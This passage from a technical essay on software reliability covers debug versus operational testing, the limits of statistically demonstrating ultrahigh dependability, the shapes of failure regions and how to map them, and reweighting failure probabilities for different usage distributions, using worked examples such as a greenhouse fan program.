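In the last case, the debug tester is almost certain to find something to repair but is less likely to reach the target than a tester who samples from ordinary use. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme form of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which repairs keep appearing to succeed but don't benefit users.

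The better method can also change as testing continues. In another example, a program has one failure region with usage weight 0.001 that debug testers find easily and 19 regions of weight 0.0001 each that they almost never find. After 400 runs, debug testing has reduced θ to 0.00226 on average and operational testing to 0.00250. The two methods give the same average θ at about 1,318 runs. After 10,000 runs, operational testing has reduced it to 0.0007, while debug testing remains at 0.0019 because the small regions are still there.

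These cases are constructed, and nobody knows how often real programs resemble them, but they undermine the general claims on both sides. Supporters of Cleanroom, a development method that largely omits debug testing, argue that operational testing finds failures in proportion to how much they matter. The testing specialist Boris Beizer replied that the method leads to false confidence. The calculations suggest that operational testing is safer for a tester with poor hunches, but that only debug testing has much chance of improving a program that already fails very rarely. Debug testing cannot be used to estimate θ, however, because the share of its runs that fail has no fixed relation to θ.

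### Very small probabilities

The number of clean runs needed is inversely proportional to θ, and for some systems it is too large to be feasible. Civil aviation usually requires critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, do not consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But without a useful prior belief, a program that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of clean testing.

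Butler and Finelli reached the same limit that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, the expected wait for the first failure with ten copies on test is 114,155 years. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the allowed failure probability is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

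One way round this is to extrapolate from debugging, as the time-based models do. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. According to the curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system, where total test time rose from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean time to failure as testing went on. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

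Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the system act on the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and fail independently, two of them fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes another's more likely, even if the teams had no contact. Engineers would have to show that the probability of a joint failure is about as small as the target for the whole system, which would take as long a test as checking the whole system directly.

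Evidence from outside the test can help, but usually not enough. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose n products so far have all succeeded. If the analyst starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.9 after eight successes. Mathematical proofs may contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

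The limit does not apply to every system. Butler and Finelli calculate that the wait for a failure at the 10⁻⁹ level falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input. Few real-time systems are that slow. Engineers can also lower the requirement by putting a simpler system behind the software, as the designers of the reactor did. A program may also be this reliable even if testing cannot show it before release. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers had that evidence only after many copies had been in service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, but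 also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Common errors

Most misleading estimates come from tests that the tester did not draw from P. A suite of boundary cases gives the failure probability for a user who enters only boundary cases, and combining it with a random sample from P gives an estimate that is valid for neither that user nor real use. Gaps in the test inputs are harder to notice. Suppose a simulator never generates one kind of demand that accounts for 1 in 200 real ones. The program could fail on every such demand, giving θ = 0.005, and still complete 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the test inputs cover all the kinds of use but in the wrong proportions, an analyst who knows both distributions can sometimes reweight the results.

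The order of the runs matters too. In the reactor case, the testers drew the demands at random but, for convenience, ran them in batches, one type of accident at a time. Littlewood and Wright point out that the testers then had to complete all the runs before drawing a conclusion, because the first failure in the batch order need not be the first in the random order.

An oracle that misses failures makes a program look more reliable than it is. If it detects only half of them, 4,603 test runs with no detected failure support an upper bound of 0.002 on the failure probability instead of 0.001. The danger is greatest when the oracle is an older version of the same program, because it cannot detect failures caused by faults that both versions share.

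The third error is reusing the same test inputs after a repair. Suppose a tester runs 4,603 inputs, finds five failures, has the software repaired and runs the same inputs again. A patch that handled just those five inputs as special cases would eliminate the failures in the second run but leave θ almost unchanged. To estimate θ for the repaired software, the tester needs new inputs from P.

The regulator in the reactor case at first proposed treating a repaired program as new and repeating the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this is not always cautious, because it ignores the evidence of the failure. If the first failure comes at run 1,000, their rule requires 5,635 further clean runs, compared with 4,602 at the start. If the failure comes at run 4,602, the rule requires only 2,033. When they instead require a 99% predicted chance of 46 successes in a row, a failure always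 makes the next test at least 25 runs longer than the original. Neither rule gives credit for the repair, since the removed fault may have contributed very little to θ. Both also assume that the repair has not made the program worse, although a repair can introduce a new fault that causes any number of failures.

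## Mapping the inputs on which a program fails

Each failed test reveals one failure-causing input. Counting such inputs is enough to estimate θ, but a programmer repairing the fault, or an engineer working out which users will encounter it, needs to know which other inputs cause failures. If the fault is known, an analyst can derive its failing inputs from the program text. Otherwise, a tester can search for them by running the program on inputs near the one that failed.

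### From a fault to its region

*Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991) defines a fault's failure region as the set of all inputs on which that fault causes a failure. An input belongs to the region exactly when its run reaches the faulty code (reachability), the code then produces a wrong internal state, such as a wrong value in a variable (generation), and that state leads to a wrong output (propagation).

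For the two faults in the fan program, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the conditions are:

| Condition | Fault 1: 0.51 typed for 0.50 | Fault 2: 50 typed for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | every run | 0.90 ≤ x < 0.95 and 0.90 ≤ z < 0.95 |
| Generation | 0.50 ≤ x < 0.51 | every run that reads the entry |
| Propagation | always, as the sum is 2 points too low | always, as the sum is 45 points too high |
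| Region | 0.50 ≤ x < 0.51, any z | 0.90 ≤ x < 0.95 and 0.90 ≤ z < 0.95 |

Fault 1 produces a strip because none of its conditions involves humidity. Fault 2 produces a block because the program reads the bad entry only when both readings are in range.

In a longer program, the analyst follows every path from an input statement to the fault and collects the branch conditions. These conditions often contain local variables, which the analyst replaces with the expressions that define them until only inputs remain. From the fault onwards, the analyst keeps a list of variables with wrong values, adding any variable that the program computes from them and removing any that it overwrites with a correct value. If the list becomes empty before the program prints anything, that path adds no inputs to the failure region.

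Shimeall and her or his co-workers' proof is a conditional one:

 the derived conditions pick out exactly the failing inputs if the analyst has described the fault correctly, knows what every loop does and can ignore the program's other faults. Shimeall and colleagues found the work too slow and tiring to do by hand on large programs, and wrote five software tools to help with it. They wanted the regions for checking repairs. A tester who knows the region of a fault can draw fresh inputs from it after the repair instead of repeating the old ones. Such a sample shows whether the fault is gone, but it does not estimate θ.

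### When a wrong formula gives the right answer

Some inputs reach a fault and still produce a correct output. Shimeall and colleagues analyse a function that decides whether a rectangle, seen from a given point, spans less than 90 degrees. When the rectangle is to the viewer's left at eye level, the angle runs between its two right-hand corners, but the faulty line uses the lower left corner instead of the lower right.

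Suppose that the rectangle is 3 units tall, its middle is at eye level and its right-hand side is 1 unit away. The true angle is 112.6 degrees, so the answer should be no. The result depends on the rectangle's width:

| Width | Angle computed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112.6° | no (correct) |
| 1 | 93.2° | no (correct) |
| 2 | 82.9° | yes (wrong) |

At width 0 the two lower corners coincide, so the generation condition is not met. At width 1 the angle is wrong but still above 90 degrees, so the error does not propagate. For this position and height, the function fails only on rectangles wider than 1.25.

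Rounding can also remove inputs from a failure region. Suppose the fan's motor accepts only multiples of 5%, so the program's last line rounds the speed to the nearest one. In the strip, the program's sum is 2 points too low. If the sum should be 47, the program gets 45, and both round to 45. If it should be 48, the program gets 46, which rounds to 45 instead of 50. The output is still wrong only where the correct sum ends in 3, 4, 8 or 9. The table entry changes every 0.05 of humidity, so the strip breaks into pieces of that height. If the last digits are evenly spread, about 8 of the 20 pieces still fail, and the strip's area falls from 0.01 to 0.004. Each remaining failure is off by 5 points instead of 2.

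### Overlapping faults and repairs that make things worse

The failure set is not always the union of the regions derived for each fault separately. Suppose the fan program has a third fault, which makes all 20 table entries for x from 0.50 to 0.55 2 points too high. Alone, Fault 3 would cause failures throughout a band of area 0.05. But for x between 0.50 and 0.51, Fault 1 makes the base speed 2 points too low, so the errors cancel and the output is correct. If Fault 3 made the entries 2 points too low instead, the errors in that strip would add up to 4 points.

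| Error in the table entries | θ with all three faults | θ after repairing Fault 1 | θ after repairing Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 too high | 0.0425 | 0.0525 | 0.0125 |
| 2 too low | 0.0525 | 0.0525 | 0.0125 |

In the first row, a correct repair of Fault 1 enlarges the failure set because it exposes the part of Fault 3 that Fault 1 was masking. In the second row, the same repair leaves θ unchanged because Fault 3 still causes a failure on every input in the strip. Neither row fits Frankl and colleagues' assumption that each repair removes one whole failure region and adds nothing. A tester who measures a higher θ after a repair should therefore look for a previously masked fault as well as a mistake in the repair.

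A fault that crashes the program early hides any faults in the lines that follow. The inputs that crash are already failures, so repairing the crash cannot enlarge the failure set. The repair may shrink the set by less than the programmer expected, though, because some of those inputs may then fail because of a later fault.

Faults in separately written programs can overlap too. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes an analysis by Knight and Susan Brilliant of the 27 programs from Knight's experiment with Leveson. Two faults very rarely caused the same failures on exactly the same inputs. Much more often, they caused the same wrong output on some inputs and separate failures on others. A tester who checks one version's output against another's will therefore miss some of a fault's failures but can usually still find the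 fault.

### Points, blocks and strips

Chan and colleagues (1996) sorted patterns of failing inputs into block, strip and point patterns. According to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), a block pattern consists of one or a few compact regions, and a strip pattern is long and narrow. In a point pattern, the failing inputs are scattered through the domain. Chan and colleagues expected block and strip patterns to be more common than point patterns.

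The three conditions suggest which faults produce which shape. A wrong limit in a single comparison, such as Fault 1, gives a strip, because it affects a thin slice of one input's range whatever the values of the other inputs. If the comparison involves a sum or difference of inputs, the strip is tilted. A fault that causes failures only when several inputs are each within a range, such as Fault 2, gives a block. Tests for equality or for remainders give points. For example, if the fan program crashed whenever both readings, counted in thousandths, were multiples of 10, it would fail on 100 × 100 = 10,000 isolated inputs out of a million.

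White and Cohen (1980) based a testing method on faults of the first type. According to *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008), the tester divides the input domain by program path and picks inputs on or near the borders between the parts. The fan program has one such border, at x = 0.51. Tests at 0.510 and 0.509 would find Fault 1, because the correct base speed at 0.509 is 42 and the program uses 40. They would miss Fault 2, because the program reads the table without branching and so has no border around the bad entry.

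### The effect of dimension

The number of inputs affects blocks and strips very differently. Suppose that the fan program read more sensors, each with values from 0 up to 1, and that the bad table entry applied only when every reading was between 0.90 and 0.95. Under uniform use with independent readings, the regions would have these weights:

| Number of inputs | Strip of width 0.01 | Block of side 0.05 | Average runs to hit the block |
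|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.000125 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00000625 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹³ |

The strip's weight stays the same however many inputs there are, because it restricts only one of them. The block restricts every input, so each additional sensor divides its weight by 20. With ten sensors, a tester making 1,000 runs a second would need more than 300 years on average to hit the block. To keep a weight of 0.0025 in ten dimensions, a block would need sides of 0.55, more than half the range of every input.

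A fault's weight depends on how many inputs its conditions restrict, not on how many the program reads. A fault whose conditions restrict two of ten inputs to a twentieth of their range each still has weight 0.0025. In programs with many inputs, random testing will therefore mostly find faults that depend on a few of them.

The table also assumes that the readings are independent. Readings from ten temperature sensors in the same greenhouse would rise and fall together. If they always agreed exactly and their common value were uniform, the block would have weight 0.05, about 500 billion times the figure in the table.

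### Evidence that failing inputs cluster

Ammann and Knight published some of the earliest maps of failure regions in 1988. Knight's report contains an earlier version of this work. Ammann and Knight used the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, which decide from a list of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each radar point has two coordinates between −40 and 40. They varied two of the coordinates in an input over a fine grid, kept the others fixed and marked the grid points where the program gave a wrong output.

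Two cross-sections show the failure regions of two different faults. One comes from inputs of 15 radar points (30 dimensions), with grid points 0.2 apart, and the other from inputs of 9 radar points (18 dimensions), with grid points 0.000001 apart. At the resolution of the scans, neither region had any correct outputs inside its boundary. Their sizes were very different, as the grid spacings suggest. The experiment's original test data were rounded to the nearest 0.1, so a region that needed the finer grid would have looked like an isolated point in those tests.

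A second measurement in the same work covers seven faults. Ammann and Knight took inputs known to fail, moved every radar point a small distance in a random direction and ran the program again. Their aim was a system that recovers from a failure by retrying with slightly altered data, but the results also indicate how wide the regions are. For four of the seven faults, moving the points by 0.001 was enough to make the failure disappear in practically every case. The shares of retries that still failed for the other three were:

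| Fault | Moved by 0.001 | Moved by 0.01 | Moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Of the two faults with published cross-sections, 6.3 was one of the four that disappeared at the smallest distance, and 6.2 was at the opposite extreme.

Other researchers reported similar findings. According to Shimeall and colleagues, Dunham and Finelli applied the same sampling method to other software and called the regions "error crystals". Dunham and Finelli's *Real-time software failure characterization* (1990) describes a series of NASA studies of how aerospace software fails. Chen and colleagues list Finelli's 1991 account of the NASA experiments among three independent studies that observed clustering. They also cite Bishop (1993), who studied faulty programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. All the failures he detected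 lay in contiguous regions, which he called "blob defects", and he offered a theoretical explanation for them.

Smoothness partly explains why failing inputs cluster in numerical programs. If the required and actual outputs both change smoothly around an input and differ there by more than the tolerance, they also differ by more than the tolerance at all inputs close enough to it. This argument does not cover programs that compare for equality, use remainders or process text, where neighbouring inputs can lead to unrelated results.

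The studies also share a bias, because researchers can map only the faults they have found, and random tests seldom find a fault that fails on a few scattered inputs. Schneckenburger and Mayer examined typical failure patterns in a 2007 paper, listed on an Ulm University project page that describes clustering as a common assumption that has "not yet been shown".

A larger survey leaves the question of shape open. Ahmad and Oriol, in *Evaluation of ADFD and ADFD+ techniques*, ran automatic tests on 4,000 classes from 106 open-source Java packages and found failure regions in 57. They classified 50 of these as strips, two as points, one as a block and four as mixtures. But they assigned the shapes by counting neighbouring failures, with up to 5 making a point, 6 to 49 a block and 50 or more a strip, so a solid 10-by-10 square of failing inputs would count as a strip. In 47 of the 57 cases the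 method under test had only one input, so the region could only be a set of intervals. The tool also tried boundary values first, and it counted only unexpected exceptions as failures, so it missed wrong results returned normally.

Some of the failing regions in the survey are large and simple. One method failed for every negative number. Another ran out of memory for every value above about 698 million, and Ahmad and Oriol note that this limit would change on a different machine.

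Where failing inputs cluster, a test near one that passed is likely to pass too, so testers can find a failure sooner by spreading their tests out. In adaptive random testing, the tester generates, say, ten random candidates for each test and runs the one farthest from all previous tests. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports Chen and Merkel's finding that even a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of a failure region needs, on average, at least half as many tests as random testing. With θ = 0.0125 under uniform use, that means at least 40 runs instead of 80.

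### Tracing a region from one failing input

Huang and colleagues developed a method for finding the boundary of a failure region from a single failing input. The tester picks a direction and a step length, and the search moves in that direction until the program gives a correct output, which means the search has left the region. It then moves back by half the step. When it is inside the region again, it reverses direction and halves the step once more.

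Suppose that a run of the fan program has failed at x = 0.504, and the search moves towards higher temperatures with a step of 0.008:

| x tested | Output | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.512 | correct | back 0.004 |
| 0.508 | wrong | forward 0.002 |
| 0.510 | correct | back 0.001 |
| 0.509 | wrong | forward 0.0005 |
| 0.5095 | wrong | forward 0.0005 |
| 0.5100 | correct | back 0.00025 |
| 0.50975 | wrong | forward 0.000125 |

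The search converges on the edge of the strip at 0.51. The tester repeats the search in many directions and estimates the failing region as the smallest convex shape that contains all the failing points found.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing directions. The first searches only parallel to the axes, and the second also searches along the diagonals. Both use each boundary point they find as a new starting point. The third always starts from the original failing input and picks each new direction to differ as much as possible from the earlier ones. They scored each method by dividing the size of the estimated region by that of the true region, so 1 means complete recovery.

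The simulations covered 504 combinations of settings in two, three and four dimensions. The regions occupied 0.001 or 0.005 of the domain's volume, were rectangular or elliptical and up to 100 times as long as they were wide, and lay at seven angles. All three methods did worse with more dimensions and with thinner regions, while the size of the region made little difference. For regions 100 times as long as wide, the fixed directions recovered the whole region in the best cases, where it was parallel to the axes, and less than a tenth of it in the worst. The varied directions were much less sensitive to the angle.

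The tests on real code used six small numerical programs with deliberately inserted faults, such as a changed constant or comparison. In two of them, the failing inputs formed a strip. One strip was tilted by 45 degrees, and searching parallel to the axes did worst on it. The other lay in a four-dimensional domain and depended on only one of the four inputs. The same method did best there, recovering nearly all of the region with 2,000 boundary points, while the other two methods recovered more than 80% with 5,000. No method was best on all six programs, and a tester who does not yet know the shape of the region cannot know which to choose.

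The method assumes that the program has only one failure region and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region is L-shaped, the estimate will include inputs that work. The broken strip that rounding produces would cause the same problem, and a search with a long step might also jump from one piece to another. The number of diagonals doubles with each input, so searching along them would require more than a billion directions for radar programs with 30 inputs. The search also needs an oracle to judge every run. If the fault was inserted on purpose, the original program can serve as the oracle, but a tester of new software usually has no such reference.

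In *A Two-Stage Algorithm for Identifying Software Failure Regions*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues first find a few boundary points, use them to estimate the centre of the failure region, and then start the main search. Ahmad and Oriol's tools instead test every input within a chosen distance of the first failure, so the result depends on that distance. For the method that fails on all negative numbers, one tool reported a region from −18 to −1 and the other from −512 to −1.

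### What the shape changes

For independent runs, θ depends only on the usage weight of the failure set, not its shape. With three-decimal sensors and uniform use, the strip from Fault 1 and the 10,000 isolated points from the remainder example each have weight 0.01. Either program has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of completing 100 independent runs without a failure, and the number of failures in a random test has the same distribution for both. A tester can therefore estimate θ and put a confidence bound on it without knowing where the failing inputs lie.

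Shape does matter when one run depends on another. If the system responds to a failure by adding 0.001 to the temperature reading and trying again, the second attempt fails nine times in ten in the strip but never with the isolated points. If it adds 0.01 instead, the second attempt always succeeds in the strip, but with the isolated points it lands on another failing input, except at the top of the range. Slowly changing readings can also cause repeated failures, since they can stay inside a strip for many runs in a row.

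The position of the failing inputs matters when the usage distribution changes. A grower whose readings never fall between 0.50 and 0.51 will never see a failure from Fault 1, whereas the isolated points are spread so evenly that most growers would encounter them about equally often.

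## Recomputing the figure for a different usage distribution

The squaring key has θ = 0 for someone who enters only numbers up to 255 and θ = 1 for someone who enters only larger ones. Any program that handles some inputs correctly and fails on others can likewise have any θ from 0 to 1, depending on how much probability the usage distribution puts on the failing inputs. A new user who is given θ = 0.02 without its usage distribution can therefore conclude only that the program works on some inputs and fails on others.

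Real groups of users differ less than that, but they can differ enough to make a prediction inaccurate. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta test (trial use before general release) did not match the expected figure, and attributes the difference to how the system was being used.

### Three growers with the same program

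Suppose three growers buy the fan program with both faults. One grows alpine plants and keeps the temperature reading x below 0.4. Another has readings spread evenly over the whole square. The third grows orchids, and in 90% of this grower's runs both readings are between 0.8 and 1.0, while in the other 10% they could be anywhere in the square.

The orchid grower's usage density is 0.1 outside the hot, humid corner. The corner has area 0.04, so the density inside it is 0.1 + 0.9/0.04 = 22.6. The strip from Fault 1 lies outside the corner and contributes 0.01 × 0.1 to the failure probability, and the block from Fault 2 lies inside it and contributes 0.0025 × 22.6.

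| Grower | Contribution of Fault 1 | Contribution of Fault 2 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine plants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even use | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Orchids | 0.0010 | 0.0565 | 0.0575 |

A change of user can also reverse a comparison between programs. Suppose one supplier's version has only Fault 1 and another's has only Fault 2. Under even use, the version with Fault 1 fails four times as often. For the orchid grower, the version with Fault 2 fails more than 56 times as often. If use is even within the corner and within the rest of the square, the two versions are equally reliable when the corner gets one run in seven (about 14%), so a buyer only needs to know whether the corner's share is above or below that.

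One program is at least as reliable as another under every usage distribution only if its failure set lies inside the other's. If each program fails on some input that the other handles, each is more reliable than the other under some usage distribution.

The benefit of a repair also depends on usage. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that shows up every five years removes 0.2. However, those intervals depend on how the customers in the records used the products. The alpine grower could run the fan program for 5,000 years without triggering Fault 2, which the orchid grower triggers about once in 18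 runs.

### Reweighting old results by subdomain

An analyst who has test results from one group of users can often reuse them for another. If the input domain divides into subdomains D_j with failure probabilities θ_j, the failure probability under a new usage distribution Q is

θ_Q = Σ Q(D_j) θ_j.

This is Brown and Lipow's weighted sum with new weights. For the fan program under even use, θ_j is 0.0025/0.04 = 0.0625 in the corner and 0.01/0.96 = 0.0104 in the rest of the square. 90.4% of the orchid grower's runs are in the corner (the 90% plus 4% of the other 10%), so θ_Q = 0.904 × 0.0625 + 0.096 × 0.0104 = 0.0575, as before.

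The industry report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares in Germany.

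The calculation assumes that the relative frequency of inputs within each subdomain stays the same. The fan program's two logic paths show how large the error can be when it doesn't. Under even use, θ is 0.0196 on the first path, where x is below 0.51, and 0.0051 on the second. The orchid grower's runs take the first path with probability 0.051 and the second with probability 0.949. Reweighting gives 0.0058, a tenth of the true value, because the grower's runs on the second path are concentrated in the corner where the bad table entry is. For the classifier, a camera that photographs cats mostly at night would cause the same kind of error. Analysts therefore need subdomains that separate the inputs whose frequency is likely to change, and these may differ from the divisions that suit the code.

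The new weights may be uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems built from several language models, estimates the weights from a usage log and carries an interval for them through to the final claim. The interval narrows as the log grows. If we know only that the corner gets between 50% and 90% of another orchid grower's runs, θ_Q lies between 0.036 and 0.057, provided that runs are spread evenly within the corner and within the rest of the input domain.

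### Weighting each run separately

When the analyst knows the density p of the old tests and the density q of the new use, each run can have its own weight, w = q/p. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

θ_Q = ∫ y q = ∫ y (q/p) p,

which is the average of y × w under the old distribution. The estimate from n old runs is therefore the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by n. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Zhao notes that testers can also plan for it, by running failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and correcting for this afterwards.

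Suppose a tester has 1,000 evenly spread runs and wants to estimate the failure probability for the orchid grower. A failure in the strip has weight 0.1 and adds 0.0001 to the estimate, while a failure in the block has weight 22.6 and adds 0.0226. Ten failures in the strip and two in the block give an estimate of 0.046, and a third failure in the block raises it to 0.069.

The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is (∫ y w q − θ_Q²)/n, which grows with the weights of the failing inputs. Here the variance is 1.27/n, compared with 0.054/n for runs drawn from the orchid grower's own use, so the 1,000 old runs give about the same precision as 43 new runs drawn from that use.

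The estimate can also look much more precise than it is. About 8% of such tests have no failure in the block. The tester would then report a θ of about 0.001, with a standard error of 0.0003 calculated from the same data, when the true value is 0.0575. The tester can detect the problem by calculating the effective sample size from the weights of all the runs, including the successful ones. This is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and here it is only about 49.

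Weighting cannot make up for inputs that the old tests never covered. If all the old runs come from the alpine grower, the estimate for the orchid grower is 0 however many runs there are, since p is 0 in both failure regions. Those runs cover only x below 0.4, which accounts for just 4% of the orchid grower's runs, so they are consistent with any value of θ_Q from 0 to 0.96.

A well-known case is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which reused Ariane 4's software for the inertial reference system, the unit that tracks a rocket's position and motion, almost unchanged. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and within 40 seconds a value became too large for its 16-bit integer. The main and backup units ran the same software on the same flight, so both shut down, and the rocket was lost. Tests of the unit had not included Ariane 5's trajectory. ESA's *Ariane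 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics among the measures that followed.

### Bounds that use only the two distributions

If the analyst has a figure for θ under the old distribution P but no record of which inputs failed, the difference between P and the new distribution Q still limits how much θ can change.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It equals ½ ∫ |q − p|. The failure set is one such set, so

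θ_Q ≤ θ_P + total variation distance.

The distance between even use and the orchid grower's use is 0.904 − 0.04 = 0.864, the difference in the corner's probability. The bound is therefore 0.0125 + 0.864 = 0.8765, which is useless. It allows for the whole corner failing, even though θ_P = 0.0125 already rules that out.

The density ratio gives a better bound. If q/p is never more than M, then

θ_Q = ∫ y (q/p) p ≤ M θ_P.

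For the orchid grower M = 22.6, and the bound is 22.6 × 0.0125 = 0.28, about five times the true 0.0575. No better bound is possible from θ_P and the two densities alone, because a program with the same total failing area of 0.0125, all in the corner, would reach it. Multiplying an upper confidence bound on θ_P by M gives one on θ_Q. After 4,603 runs without failure under even use, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that θ_P is below 0.001 and θ_Q is below 0.0226.

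The total variation bound is more useful when a few runs change completely, because the density ratio may then be infinite. Suppose 1% of runs start coming from a new source while the other 99% stay as they were. The distance is then at most 0.01, so θ rises by at most 0.01, even if the new runs fall on inputs that nobody has tested. A rise of 0.01 may be acceptable for a greenhouse fan, but not for a reactor that has to meet a limit of 0.001.

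### Clean tests in the wrong proportions

Reactor protection software has to respond to several classes of plant incident, whose exact frequencies are unknown. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what can be concluded from a failure-free test if its mix of demands differs from the mix in operation.

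Suppose that class i had n_i test demands, all successful, makes up a share Q_i of demands in use, and has an unknown failure probability θ_i. For confidence 1 − α, the bound is the highest θ_Q for which a clean test would still have had a probability of at least α. That probability is the product of the terms (1 − θ_i)^n_i, and each term is at most e^(−n_i θ_i). The sum of all the n_i θ_i therefore cannot exceed ln(1/α), and

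θ_Q = Σ (Q_i/n_i)(n_i θ_i) ≤ max(Q_i/n_i) × ln(1/α).

If a test of N demands matched real use, every Q_i/n_i would be 1/N, and the bound would be the usual ln(1/α)/N. A mismatch multiplies this bound by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test. This is the density-ratio bound again, with classes in place of single inputs.

Rare classes cause the most trouble. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean demands fall into five classes, and class 3 then turns out to be more common in use than in the test, at the expense of class 5:

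| Class | Test demands | Share of test | Share in use | Share in use ÷ share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |

If usage had matched the test distribution, the 95% bound on θ would be 0.001. With the shares in the fourth column, the factor is 51 and the bound rises to 0.051. The formula is somewhat conservative here, since an exact calculation gives 0.040. The bound rises this much because one class had only six test demands, all without failure, and at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.39 in the class.

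A relatively small number of extra tests on rare classes can limit the effect of errors in the usage shares. With 300 more failure-free demands in class 3, an error of up to 0.1 in any one share raises the bound by a factor of at most about 2.3. With 300 more in every class, which increases the total number of tests by half, the bound stays at 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest a minimum number of tests per class. Even with 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five would add no more than 250 demands to a test of 4,600.

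Dividing the number of tests by the factor gives the number that still count under the new mix. In the example, 3,000/51 is about 59. Miller and colleagues had earlier proposed discarding tests that did not fit the new distribution, and Bishop and Povyakalo supply a justification for this. They also criticise a formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) × Σ Q_i²/n_i, which can give a bound that is too low. In the example it gives about 0.006 against the exact 0.040. (They print 0.00207, which leaves out the factor ln(1/α).)

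The bound does not cover changes in usage within a class. If the fan program's tester used the two logic paths as classes, the bound for the orchid grower would be a factor of 0.949/0.49, or about 1.9, but θ rises by a factor of 4.6.

*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) addresses a related problem, in which engineers test a system's components separately. It uses linear programming to find how many tests each component should get so that failure-free results support the lowest possible bound on the whole system's failure probability.

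### A bound from the number of faults

All these methods need test results for a fixed version. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) derives a bound for a program that programmers repair as it fails, using only the number of faults N at the start and the amount of use T since then. The derivation requires that the usage distribution stays the same, that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures.

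Consider one fault that makes a run fail with probability λ. It is still in the program after T runs with probability (1 − λ)^T, so its expected contribution to the failure probability is then

λ(1 − λ)^T.

If λ is large, the fault has almost certainly gone. If λ is tiny, the fault is probably still there but hardly matters. The contribution is greatest at λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is just under 1/(eT), with e = 2.718. Adding this up for N faults gives

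expected θ after T runs < N/(eT).

A program that starts with ten faults will therefore have an expected θ below 0.001 after 3,679 runs. Frankl and colleagues' formula for operational testing sums the same terms but requires the weight of every failure region. The new bound requires only the number of regions, which analysts have to estimate from something else, such as program length.

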